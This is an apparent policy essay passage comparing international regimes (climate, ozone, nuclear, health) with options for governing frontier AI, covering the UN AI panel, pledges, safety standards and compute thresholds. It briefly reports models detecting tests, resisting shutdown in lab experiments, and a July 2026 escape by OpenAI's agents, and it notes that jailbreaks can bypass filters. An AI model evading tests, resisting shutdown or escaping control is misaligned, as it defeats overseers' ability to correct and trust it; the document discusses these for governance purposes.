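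Its work on halons, a group of fire-extinguishing chemicals that destroy ozone, shows why this is useful. Developed countries had agreed to stop producing halons at the start of 1994, except for essential uses with no practical alternative. Some governments asked for exemptions, but the panel's experts concluded that substitutes and recycled stocks would be enough, and the parties allowed no new production for essential uses that year. Governments had already agreed on the goal, so the experts only had to assess whether it could be met.

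A similar panel for AI would report which safeguards developers can already use, how often those safeguards fail and how much they add to the cost of running a model. It would need people from the companies, who know the costs but have reasons to exaggerate them. With ozone, some firms had substitutes to sell, which gave them a reason to show that a phase-out was practical. An AI developer that already pays for a safeguard might likewise want its rivals to pay for it. The bigger difficulty is that governments have not agreed on any goal for AI as definite as ending halon production, so the panel would have no treaty schedule to inform.

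### Two assessments of AI

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chairs the report, and about a hundred experts contribute. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks. When the first full edition came out in January 2025, the UK government highlighted its account of AI agents. The team published two short updates in October and November 2025 because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

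The latest edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, reported that developers had added safeguards to several models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide the content and no government approves the text.

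The UN's panel has a wider membership and covers a much wider subject. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts*. They serve for three years in a personal capacity.

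The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

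The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its members had written it in about six weeks, using data up to May. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate who chairs the panel with Bengio, called the report's contents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. She meant that 40 people had to agree on them, so the most alarming claims needed the most evidence.

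The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests and may detect when someone is testing them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory experiments, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

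The panel also documented how few organisations control the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. Companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

Its list of what scientists don't know is just as useful. The panel could not say whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth, or what AI will do to employment. Employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but the panel considered the extent of the danger poorly understood. It found little evidence on whether existing governance measures work. Its mandate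 excludes military AI, one of the main reasons governments compete over the technology.

Six weeks is very little time to cover topics ranging from children's rights to pathogens, and the panel left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The two assessments are also less independent than they look. Bengio helps lead both, and the panel cites the International AI Safety Report for some of its central claims, including that safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. A government that finds the same conclusion in both shouldn't treat them as two independent sources for it.

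The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, expects the report to inform the second meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York that May.

### Independence from governments, and from policy

Governments don't approve the text of the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this choice was contested. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence, and they prevailed. But the General Assembly didn't agree on detailed rules of procedure, so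 the panel has to write its own.

For AI, this independence seems worth the loss of shared ownership. Line-by-line approval would let the United States and China bargain over every finding about their own companies, and the United States objects to the panel's existence. The IPCC's deadlock shows that governments can delay a finding without disputing it. The panel could still copy the IPCC's earlier stages and leave out line-by-line approval. Governments could suggest questions and comment on drafts, and the panel could publish its replies, but its members would make the final decision. This would meet part of Britain's request and give developing countries some of the influence that Oweke's bloc wanted.

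Independence from companies is harder to arrange. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Excluding them would remove useful knowledge, so the sensible course is to publish their interests and keep them from leading on findings about their employers.

The panel also makes no policy recommendations. At the launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera noted no position from the panel on whether an international body should analyse models before release, and asked why. The United States had lifted its controls on Anthropic's two models the night before the launch. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence, and he cited the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. A reporter from Agence France-Presse objected that the IPCC had also focused on describing the science 30 years ago, that this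 had not worked, and that many of its experts had since started telling governments what to do.

Both have a point, but they are talking about different kinds of advice. A panel that said whether states should create an inspectorate would be answering a political question, and it would lose readers in Washington or Beijing. But governments need some factual questions answered before they decide, such as whether an outside team can test a frontier model thoroughly in 30 days, and at what cost. The ozone panels built their reputation on factual questions like this. The UN panel can already issue short thematic briefs under its mandate, and it plans one on governance measures and how to judge their effectiveness. It could use that brief to answer practical questions without recommending anything.

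### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly an AI assessment can become outdated. It is a test of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

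If an annual report had stopped collecting evidence at the end of March, it would have correctly told governments that frontier models could solve almost none of these puzzles. The next edition would not have come out until the spring of 2027, months after a model had solved them all.

On a six-year cycle, the figure of under 1% would stand until 2032. The outline would be an even bigger problem than the number, because an assessment finishing in November 2026 would have started in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, and its authors would have spent six years answering the questions that governments thought important in 2020.

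Shortening the cycle would not be enough if the IPCC's final stages stayed the same. The IPCC's physical science group stopped accepting new literature at the end of January 2021 and published its report that August. With the same gap, evidence from the end of March 2026 would have reached governments in early October, a month before Astra's score made it obsolete.

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, took 16 months to climb from 8% to 45%, according to the UN panel. Quick bulletins are also not enough by themselves. Changing the set-up raised Astra's score by almost 30 percentage points, and someone has to explain to a minister which score matters for which decision.

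Reports can stay useful for longer if they give rates of change as well as scores. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become three to eight times as long in a year, and more than a thousand times as long in six years even at the slower rate. The trend may not last, but a minister who knew about it would expect last year's score to be out of date.

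Different questions also need different timetables. Test results can change within weeks, but employment studies take a year or two because economists must wait for data. It would make sense to update capability figures every month or two, publish a brief after a serious incident, and keep the annual report for questions where researchers disagree. The panel has shown it can react quickly, since by September it had described the July escape of OpenAI's agents. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so the panel should mark them as provisional and correct them openly.

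### Evidence that only companies have

The IPCC works mainly from published research. It allows unpublished material if authors justify using it and reviewers can see it. AI companies hold some of the most important evidence about AI internally. They have models that nobody outside can test, as Bengio told reporters at the launch, and those models already write most of the code for their successors. An assessment that relies on public literature will therefore tend to describe models weaker than the companies' internal ones.

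The panel's members could ask to read confidential test results under secrecy agreements. They would learn more about the most advanced models, but readers could no longer check the panel's claims against its sources. Companies would also hesitate to show their results to 40 people, some of whom work for competitors. Full details of a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons could be dangerous to publish, so the panel would have to withhold some of its evidence.

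It would be better for a small number of independent evaluators to test the models and publish their conclusions, leaving out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. The panel could then weigh those conclusions like any other public evidence. This would work only if developers gave the evaluators proper access, including to the internal workings of their models, and let them publish unwelcome results. The panel cannot require either, so governments would have to.

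## Deciding what states promise and how promises are revised

If developers are to open their models to evaluators, the few governments that host them will have to promise other governments that they will require this access. States have used four forms of promise in the older regimes. The forms differ mainly in who decides what each state owes and how hard the promise is to change later.

### Four forms of promise

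At Kyoto in 1997, negotiators bargained over a binding emissions target for each industrialised state. The European Union accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, while Australia was allowed a rise of 8%. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against signing any treaty that exempted developing countries. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, blames negotiators who were too optimistic about what American politicians would ratify.

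States largely kept their promises under Kyoto, so Perlo is only partly right that many countries missed their targets. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that nine of the 36 states that took full part had emitted more than they promised, but all nine had covered the excess with credits, as the rules allowed. Several others met their targets easily because Soviet-era industry had collapsed after 1990. But the promises covered too little of the world's emissions, and China's emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012.

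The Non-Proliferation Treaty also divides states into two classes, counting as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The duties are unequal too, because the five nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament has no deadline and no inspectors. Changing any of this would need the consent of all five. The arrangement has lasted, but an AI treaty on the same pattern would give permanent privileges to whichever states had frontier developers on the day it was signed. The United States and China might like that, but other states would have good reason to refuse.

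The Paris Agreement did away with fixed classes by letting every state write its own promise. This attracted far more states than Kyoto had, but each could decide how much to do.

In the fourth form, states first agree on a framework convention, which sets out a common aim and a way of working together, and add specific duties later in protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. States took a similar approach to climate, but the Kyoto Protocol came five years after the climate convention and took more than seven years to enter into force. A framework can therefore save time later, but states may also leave it with almost no specific duties for a decade.

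AI already has a treaty of this kind. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention is legally binding, but *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, in Harvard International Review, reports that critics object to its exceptions for private companies and military uses. Those exceptions exclude most of what matters for frontier AI from the treaty. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

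### The Paris cycle

Pledge and review under the Paris Agreement works in four steps:

1. A state submits a pledge, officially a "nationally determined contribution". It chooses both the target and the way of measuring it, and each pledge should go further than the last.
2. Every two years, the state files a transparency report on its emissions and its progress. Outside experts check the figures and other states may ask questions, but nobody may rule that the target is too low. The poorest states and small islands have more freedom over when they report.
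3. Every five years, the parties hold a global stocktake, in which they compare the world's combined efforts with the agreement's temperature goals. The stocktake does not grade individual states.
4. States write new pledges in the light of the stocktake, and the cycle starts again.

The first stocktake ended in 2023, and new pledges, with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025. By the end of September 2025, only 60 parties, covering 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced one, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). The next stocktake is in 2028, and the dispute over the IPCC's timetable may leave it without the latest science.

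Only political pressure makes a state go further than it wants to. Harvard International Review notes that governments may hesitate to criticise a neighbour's missed target when they have missed their own, which weakens that pressure.

### What pledge and review has achieved

Each year UNEP estimates how much the world will warm by 2100. One estimate is based on policies in force, another assumes that governments keep their pledges, and a third assumes that they also meet their longer-term net-zero targets. The latest figures come from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), which covers the report UNEP published in October.

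| UNEP report | Policies in force | Pledges kept | Pledges and net-zero targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 1.9°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 1.9°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

Small movements in this table don't mean much. A third of the improvement between 2024 and 2025 came from changes in UNEP's methods. The 2026 outlook got worse because the United States left the agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards, as Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, explained in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

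The comparison with 2015 is more encouraging. Projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C when states adopted the agreement, according to UNEP. The 2026 projections are 0.2 to 0.7°C lower under policies in force, or 0.4 to 0.9°C lower if governments keep their pledges. UNEP does not specify in its summary whether the old range assumed pledges or policies, so the smaller fall is safer to quote. Either way, projected warming still far exceeds the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C.

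Paris probably contributed to that fall by giving every environment ministry a regular deadline and a reason to ask for more, but it would be rash to credit the agreement with most of it. UNEP presents the fall as progress made during the agreement's first ten years, which doesn't mean the agreement caused it. The Mail & Guardian reports that solar capacity grew seven times as fast as in UNEP's 2015 scenarios, but governments had been subsidising solar panels since long before Paris. UNEP's review of more than 220 evaluations of climate policies found that electricity-sector policies cut emissions by 9% on average, compared with what would have happened without them, and carbon taxes and trading schemes by 5% to 13%. The evaluations don't show whether governments would have adopted the same policies without the agreement.

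The record on individual pledges is also hard to interpret, because a state that meets an easy target will look more reliable than one that narrowly misses a hard target. Under current policies, only six members of the G20 group of large economies are likely to meet their 2030 targets: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. India's target is for emissions relative to the size of its economy, so India can meet it while its total emissions rise.

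The gap between climate pledges and policies narrowed in 2026, largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge with the country's current policies in its calculations after the US withdrawal. This matters for scoring AI companies on how well they keep their promises, because a company can improve its score by promising less.

### Tightening a rule without a new treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten their duties much more quickly through a procedure called adjustment, set out in Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Expert panels first report on the science and the available substitutes. The secretariat then circulates any proposed change at least six months before the parties meet. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the change with two-thirds of those voting, including a majority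 of the developing countries that have extra time to comply and a majority of the other states. The change then binds every party without national ratification, even those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

In 1987 the parties agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1999. Through adjustments in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992, they changed this to a complete phase-out in industrialised countries by 1996. The London adjustments took a little over eight months to enter into force.

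Adjustment works only for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. The parties adopted the amendment in 2016, and 172 had joined it by January 2026. That is an excellent result for a treaty, but the process took far longer than an adjustment.

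The International Health Regulations use a different shortcut, an opt-out rule under which a state that does not object is taken to have consented. South Centre (2025), a research organisation set up by developing countries, contrasts this rule with the Pandemic Agreement, which cannot take effect until enough states have ratified it. Ratification requires governments to act, and they are often slow to do so even for treaties they support.

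States have also used the opt-out rule to shorten its own deadlines. They had 18 months to object to amendments adopted in 2022, which took effect after 24 months. Those amendments cut the periods to 10 and 12 months for later amendments. A larger set, which the assembly adopted in June 2024 in response to COVID-19, entered into force on 19 September 2025. The United States and a few other countries rejected it, mostly on grounds of national sovereignty.

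AI rules will need a similar procedure, but copying the Montreal rule exactly would be awkward. Its double majority protects rich and poor countries from each other. The obvious equivalent for AI would require a majority of the states that host frontier developers and a majority of those that don't. Since the leading developers are all in the United States and China, a majority of host states would have to include both, giving each a veto. The opt-out rule avoids the veto but lets either country exempt itself, which may be no better.

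Both procedures are also slow compared with the pace of AI. Montreal's six months' notice and six-month delay add up to a year. A treaty could let a technical committee change a threshold within 60 days unless a set number of states objected. The change would expire unless the parties confirmed it at their next yearly meeting. Governments would give up little by agreeing to this, since a bad change would not last long.

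### From alarm to binding rule

States usually take a long time to agree on a first binding rule. The dates below are partly a matter of judgement, especially for climate. Measured from 1988, when the IPCC began and NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming was under way, the Kyoto Protocol took nine years instead of 18.

| Problem | First alarm | Binding rule agreed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
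| Ozone | 1974: chemists warn that CFCs could destroy ozone | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| Climate | 1979: first World Climate Conference | 1997: Kyoto Protocol | 18 |
| Nuclear safeguards | 1945: first use of atomic bombs | 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 |
| Pandemics, first rules | 1851: first international conference on quarantine | 1892: convention on cholera and shipping | 41 |
| Pandemics, revision after SARS | 2003: SARS outbreak | 2005: new International Health Regulations | 2 |
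| Pandemics, revision after COVID-19 | 2020: COVID-19 emergency | 2024: amended regulations | 4 |

Entry into force added anything from one to eight years.

The health revisions were so much quicker partly because states already had regulations to revise and an assembly with the power to revise them. An existing agreement also helped states act quickly on ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and states agreed the Montreal Protocol little more than two years later. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause, but the discovery alarmed the public. States had signed the Vienna Convention two months before the report, so diplomats already had a forum for negotiating. They also settled for a modest first cut in CFCs, which made agreement easier, and could raise it later without starting again.

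Nuclear safeguards advanced because the Soviet Union and the United States, though enemies, both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rivals can write rules together when most of the restrictions fall on others, which would not be the case for frontier AI.

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 caused alarm somewhat like that over the ozone hole, but diplomats had no AI equivalent of the Vienna Convention to respond through. In 2025, Perlo had urged governments to start drafting an agreement before severe risks became concrete, so that a text would be ready if they did. The ozone case supports this advice, because diplomats already had the Vienna Convention when the ozone hole caused alarm. A weak framework with a good procedure for tightening it may be more useful than a stronger treaty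 that states cannot easily change.

### What AI companies promised in Seoul

Companies have made more specific promises about frontier AI than states have. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company tested its models for severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

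Companies kept the promise to publish fairly well. In March 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies, including the leading American developers. One of the 12 was a draft from Elon Musk's xAI. Before Seoul, only a few companies had published anything of the kind.

The promise not to deploy dangerous models is much harder to judge because each company chooses its own thresholds, runs most of its own tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that never reports crossing one may have been careful or may have set lenient thresholds. The companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, but their record is patchy. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. It explained the delay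 by saying that the release had been experimental.

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would publicly acknowledge relaxing them. The clause is candid, and keeping a safeguard that had become pointless would make little sense. But if other companies reason the same way, the least careful of them can set the standard for the rest.

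The Seoul commitments completed only the first of the Paris cycle's four steps, making pledges. No outside experts checked the companies' progress in a common format, there was no stocktake, and nobody set a date for stronger pledges.

### The summits and the UN Global Dialogue

The Paris summit would have been the natural place for a first review, but its hosts had a wider agenda, and discussions ranged from AI's electricity use to tools for less common languages. Perlo, writing just afterwards, described the mood as distinctly anti-regulation. The United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration. India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Switzerland will hold one in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028.

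Because each host sets the agenda, a promise made at one summit can easily be dropped at the next. Switzerland seems aware of this, since its government wants Geneva to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The official priorities are broad, covering AI as a driver of prosperity and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. A modest and useful addition would be a public report on each company's progress on the Seoul commitments, with a date set for the next report. This would not require a treaty or an American signature.

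The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a more regular and much larger forum. The General Assembly created it, and every government has an equal seat. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as chairs. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions beforehand. In these submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Any government that wants safety promises from the whole UN should therefore expect to offer help with training and access in return.

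Participants called for a move from abstract ethics to practical implementation, but the Dialogue is a place for discussion and produced no binding commitments. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that week that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She may be right about binding rules, but pledge and review needs much less agreement, because states only have to settle what a pledge should cover and when to report on it.

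### An "AI Paris Agreement"

Several writers have drawn that conclusion. The most ambitious version is *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, an article in Pearls and Irritations by Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister. She proposes combining the flexible commitments of climate diplomacy with the testing and verification of nuclear control. Her agreement would define frontier models, set thresholds for closer scrutiny, protect model weights, and require incident reports and independent tests of dangerous systems. Technical bodies would update the commitments, and political bodies could impose consequences for ignoring them.

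This is a sensible list, but Palacio's plan is closer to a safeguards treaty with regular updates than to the Paris Agreement. States joined Paris so readily because they chose their own targets and faced no penalties for missing them. Common thresholds, compulsory tests and consequences would remove those attractions, and Palacio would have to persuade the United States and China to join without them.

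*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* follows the Paris model more closely. It proposes phasing in voluntary commitments, scrutiny by other states and shared goals, with technical help for developing countries and separate arrangements for different areas of AI. The separate arrangements are the best part of the proposal, because a state might pledge a great deal on biological weapons and very little on military AI, and a single combined pledge would hide the difference.

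The main argument for starting with pledges is speed. The Paris Agreement entered into force less than 11 months after states adopted it, while Kyoto took more than seven years. The Seoul commitments came six months after the first AI summit. Even weak pledges create a record, and before companies published their frameworks, outsiders had little to compare and would have found it harder to notice when a company loosened its own rules. Early pledges also show negotiators which duties the parties can accept, and these can go into a treaty later.

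One objection to pledges is that they restrain states least where competition is strongest. A country that cuts its emissions more than its neighbours may lose some industry, but it also gets cleaner air and perhaps a lead in solar panels or electric cars. An AI developer that delays a model for six months of testing may lose customers to a rival, and its government may fear losing a military advantage. For this reason, Harvard International Review argues that the United States and China will probably be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate. Partial success also helps less where AI safety depends on the least careful participant, as it does in guarding model weights.

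The objection is strong against pledges to slow down or hold back a model. It is weaker against pledges that put a developer at little disadvantage even if its rivals cheat, such as reporting serious incidents, publishing test results in a common format, or refusing help with biological weapons. Governments could collect those pledges now. More demanding pledges could be conditional. A state could promise to require a fixed period of outside testing before release if the other host states did the same. Many developing countries already make part of their Paris pledges conditional on money from abroad. A pledge conditional on a rival's behaviour requires less trust than an unconditional one, but each side would still need to see what the other was doing.

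## Writing safety standards and choosing what triggers them

A government that promises to require outside testing of AI models before release must also specify which models need a test and what counts as passing. Nuclear regulators took several decades to work out both for reactors, with far better evidence than AI regulators have today.

### How the IAEA writes a safety standard

The IAEA's safety standards come in three tiers. The top tier, the Safety Fundamentals, is a short document of ten principles. The first principle gives whoever runs a facility the main responsibility for its safety. The Safety Requirements use "shall" to turn the principles into duties. One is that a reactor must have at least two different and independent shutdown systems. The Safety Guides use "should" to recommend ways of meeting the requirements, but other measures are acceptable if they work equally well.

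A new standard starts as an outline, which committees of national experts must approve before anyone drafts the text. Member states then have about four months to comment on the draft. Once the committees have dealt with the comments, a commission of senior officials, mostly regulators, endorses the text. Fundamentals and requirements also need approval from the agency's board, but guides don't. The process usually takes several years.

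Most of these texts are not binding until a government turns them into law. The Netherlands adapted IAEA requirements and guides and attached them to its reactor licences. The European Union put the main principles into a directive that its members must follow. The UN includes the agency's rules on transporting radioactive material in its model rules on dangerous goods, which the binding codes for ships and aircraft follow. A country building its first reactor saves years of work by starting from the agency's text, and the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety can use the same text as a benchmark when they review one another's reports.

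AI standards could use the same tiers as the IAEA's safety standards. A principle such as the developer's responsibility for its models could stay the same for decades, just as the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals have not changed since 2006. Test methods and numerical limits belong in guides, which a technical body could revise without reopening the whole standard. That body would have to work much faster than the IAEA's committees, because a guide that took four years to write would describe models few people still used.

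### Defence in depth and the odds of a meltdown

Reactor designers assume that any single safeguard may fail. Defence in depth means putting several independent layers of protection between a fault and the public. The IAEA's version has five:

1. Build and run the plant well enough that faults are rare.
2. Detect faults and correct them before they become accidents.
3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for, for instance with emergency cooling.
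4. Limit the damage from worse accidents, chiefly by keeping the containment building intact.
5. Protect people outside the plant if radioactive material escapes.

The accidents in the third layer are called design-basis accidents, and regulators require a plant to withstand each one within set limits. A standard example is a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Under American rules, the emergency cooling must then keep the metal tubes around the fuel below about 1,200°C, which gives engineers a definite limit to check a design against. But the method is only as good as the list of accidents. The operator of the Fukushima plant had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one that struck in 2011 was more than twice as high. It flooded the back-up generators and much of the electrical equipment, so several layers failed together.

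Regulators also want to know how often all the layers will fail. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each happens. They multiply each estimate by the chance that each safety system then fails, and add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in reactor core damage. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its generators fail to start once in 1,000 such cases, and the operators fail to restore cooling in a tenth of those. That sequence would damage the core about once in 200,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the analysts have allowed for causes that disable several systems at once, as the tsunami did.

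A probabilistic risk target sets an upper limit on how often a bad outcome is expected. In 1999 an IAEA advisory group recommended less than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation for existing reactors, and one per 100,000 years for new ones. The world has a little over 400 power reactors. If 400 of them just met the target for existing reactors, severe core damage would occur somewhere every 25 years on average, with a 63% chance of at least one case in any given 25 years. If they just met the target for new reactors, the average gap would be 250 years.

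The record is somewhat worse than the older target. Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Three accidents are too few for a precise comparison, and all of them involved old designs.

### Does frontier AI have the same foundations?

Nuclear standards rest on well-understood physics, so engineers can calculate how hot the fuel will get after a pipe breaks. No comparable theory predicts which abilities a model will have after training, or how it will respond to a new kind of request.

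Reactors also come in few designs, and about 70% are pressurised water reactors, so a fault in one plant can alert operators of many others. A fault in one frontier AI model is a less reliable guide to faults in others, even though a handful of companies make these models and use broadly the same basic design. Two models of the same design can behave very differently after different training, and developers replace models within months.

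AI's operating record is large enough to measure common failures, but rare ones are much harder to measure. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million representative uses without one. It must repeat this for each new model, and the result doesn't cover attackers, who don't behave like representative users. Nuclear analysts avoid this problem by estimating the rate of meltdowns from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates.

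Most developers and governments accept the same broad categories of AI failure modes, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But they have not agreed on the sequences of events that would lead to each, which a nuclear analyst would need to begin an analysis.

A numerical risk target for frontier AI would therefore be mostly guesswork for now, which is a problem for the idea of borrowing such targets from nuclear regulation. Hatz found this idea in some of the newer work.

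Defence in depth is more useful because it doesn't depend on knowing precise odds. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters on questions and answers, watch for accounts that keep trying, and prepare to switch the model off. Keeping these layers independent is difficult. A trick that gets past the model may also get past a filter built from a similar model, and anyone who downloads open weights can leave the filters out. A good standard would require developers to test the layers together, against attackers who can adapt.

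AI regulators could also borrow the idea of design-basis accidents from nuclear safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and evaluators compare the two groups' success. Regulators could require every developer to pass tests on the same list of scenarios, and add to the list after each serious incident. The July escape of OpenAI's agents would be an obvious addition.

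### What makes a duty begin

Climate negotiators have an unusually convenient threshold. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have emitted, so scientists can convert a temperature goal into a carbon budget. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. That was about 12 years of emissions at the rate of the time. Governments have never divided the budget among themselves, but they can use it to see how far their pledges fall short.

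Nuclear regulators attach a licence to a site, so they know where to send inspectors. The operator needs the licence before loading any fuel, which means its duties begin before the site becomes dangerous.

AI has no such conversion or site. Legislators have mostly used training compute instead, sometimes together with company size. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses both, and most duties apply only if a developer meets both thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The compute figure includes later training through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. A Michigan bill uses spending instead of compute, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

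| Rule | What triggers the main duties |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, and company revenue above $500 million a year |
| Michigan bill | Company spending of at least $100 million in a year, including $5 million on one model |
| Company safety frameworks | Tests suggesting a dangerous ability that the company listed in advance |

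Compute has advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and a regulator can check that figure against the developer's chips and electricity bills. A dangerous ability, by contrast, may become apparent only once the company's own staff are using the model.

### The compute threshold and Anthropic's models

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in a post that these included some that advanced the frontier. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the post in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

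This seriously undermines the 10²⁶ threshold. California's legislators wanted to cover the models most likely to cause a catastrophe, but most of SB 53's duties don't apply to models below that line, however capable they are. There had been earlier signs that the threshold was flawed. In 2025 OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The Carnegie Endowment noted that the threshold missed DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones.

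Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, the same as the EU's. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting rules that would cover more of its own models, although it also has enough revenue to afford the paperwork.

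David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made that second point in November, objecting that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His worry about costs is reasonable, and keeping a revenue test would address most of it. But he also said that 10²⁵ was about 100 times below the level of leading models, and Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that some leading models were much closer to the threshold.

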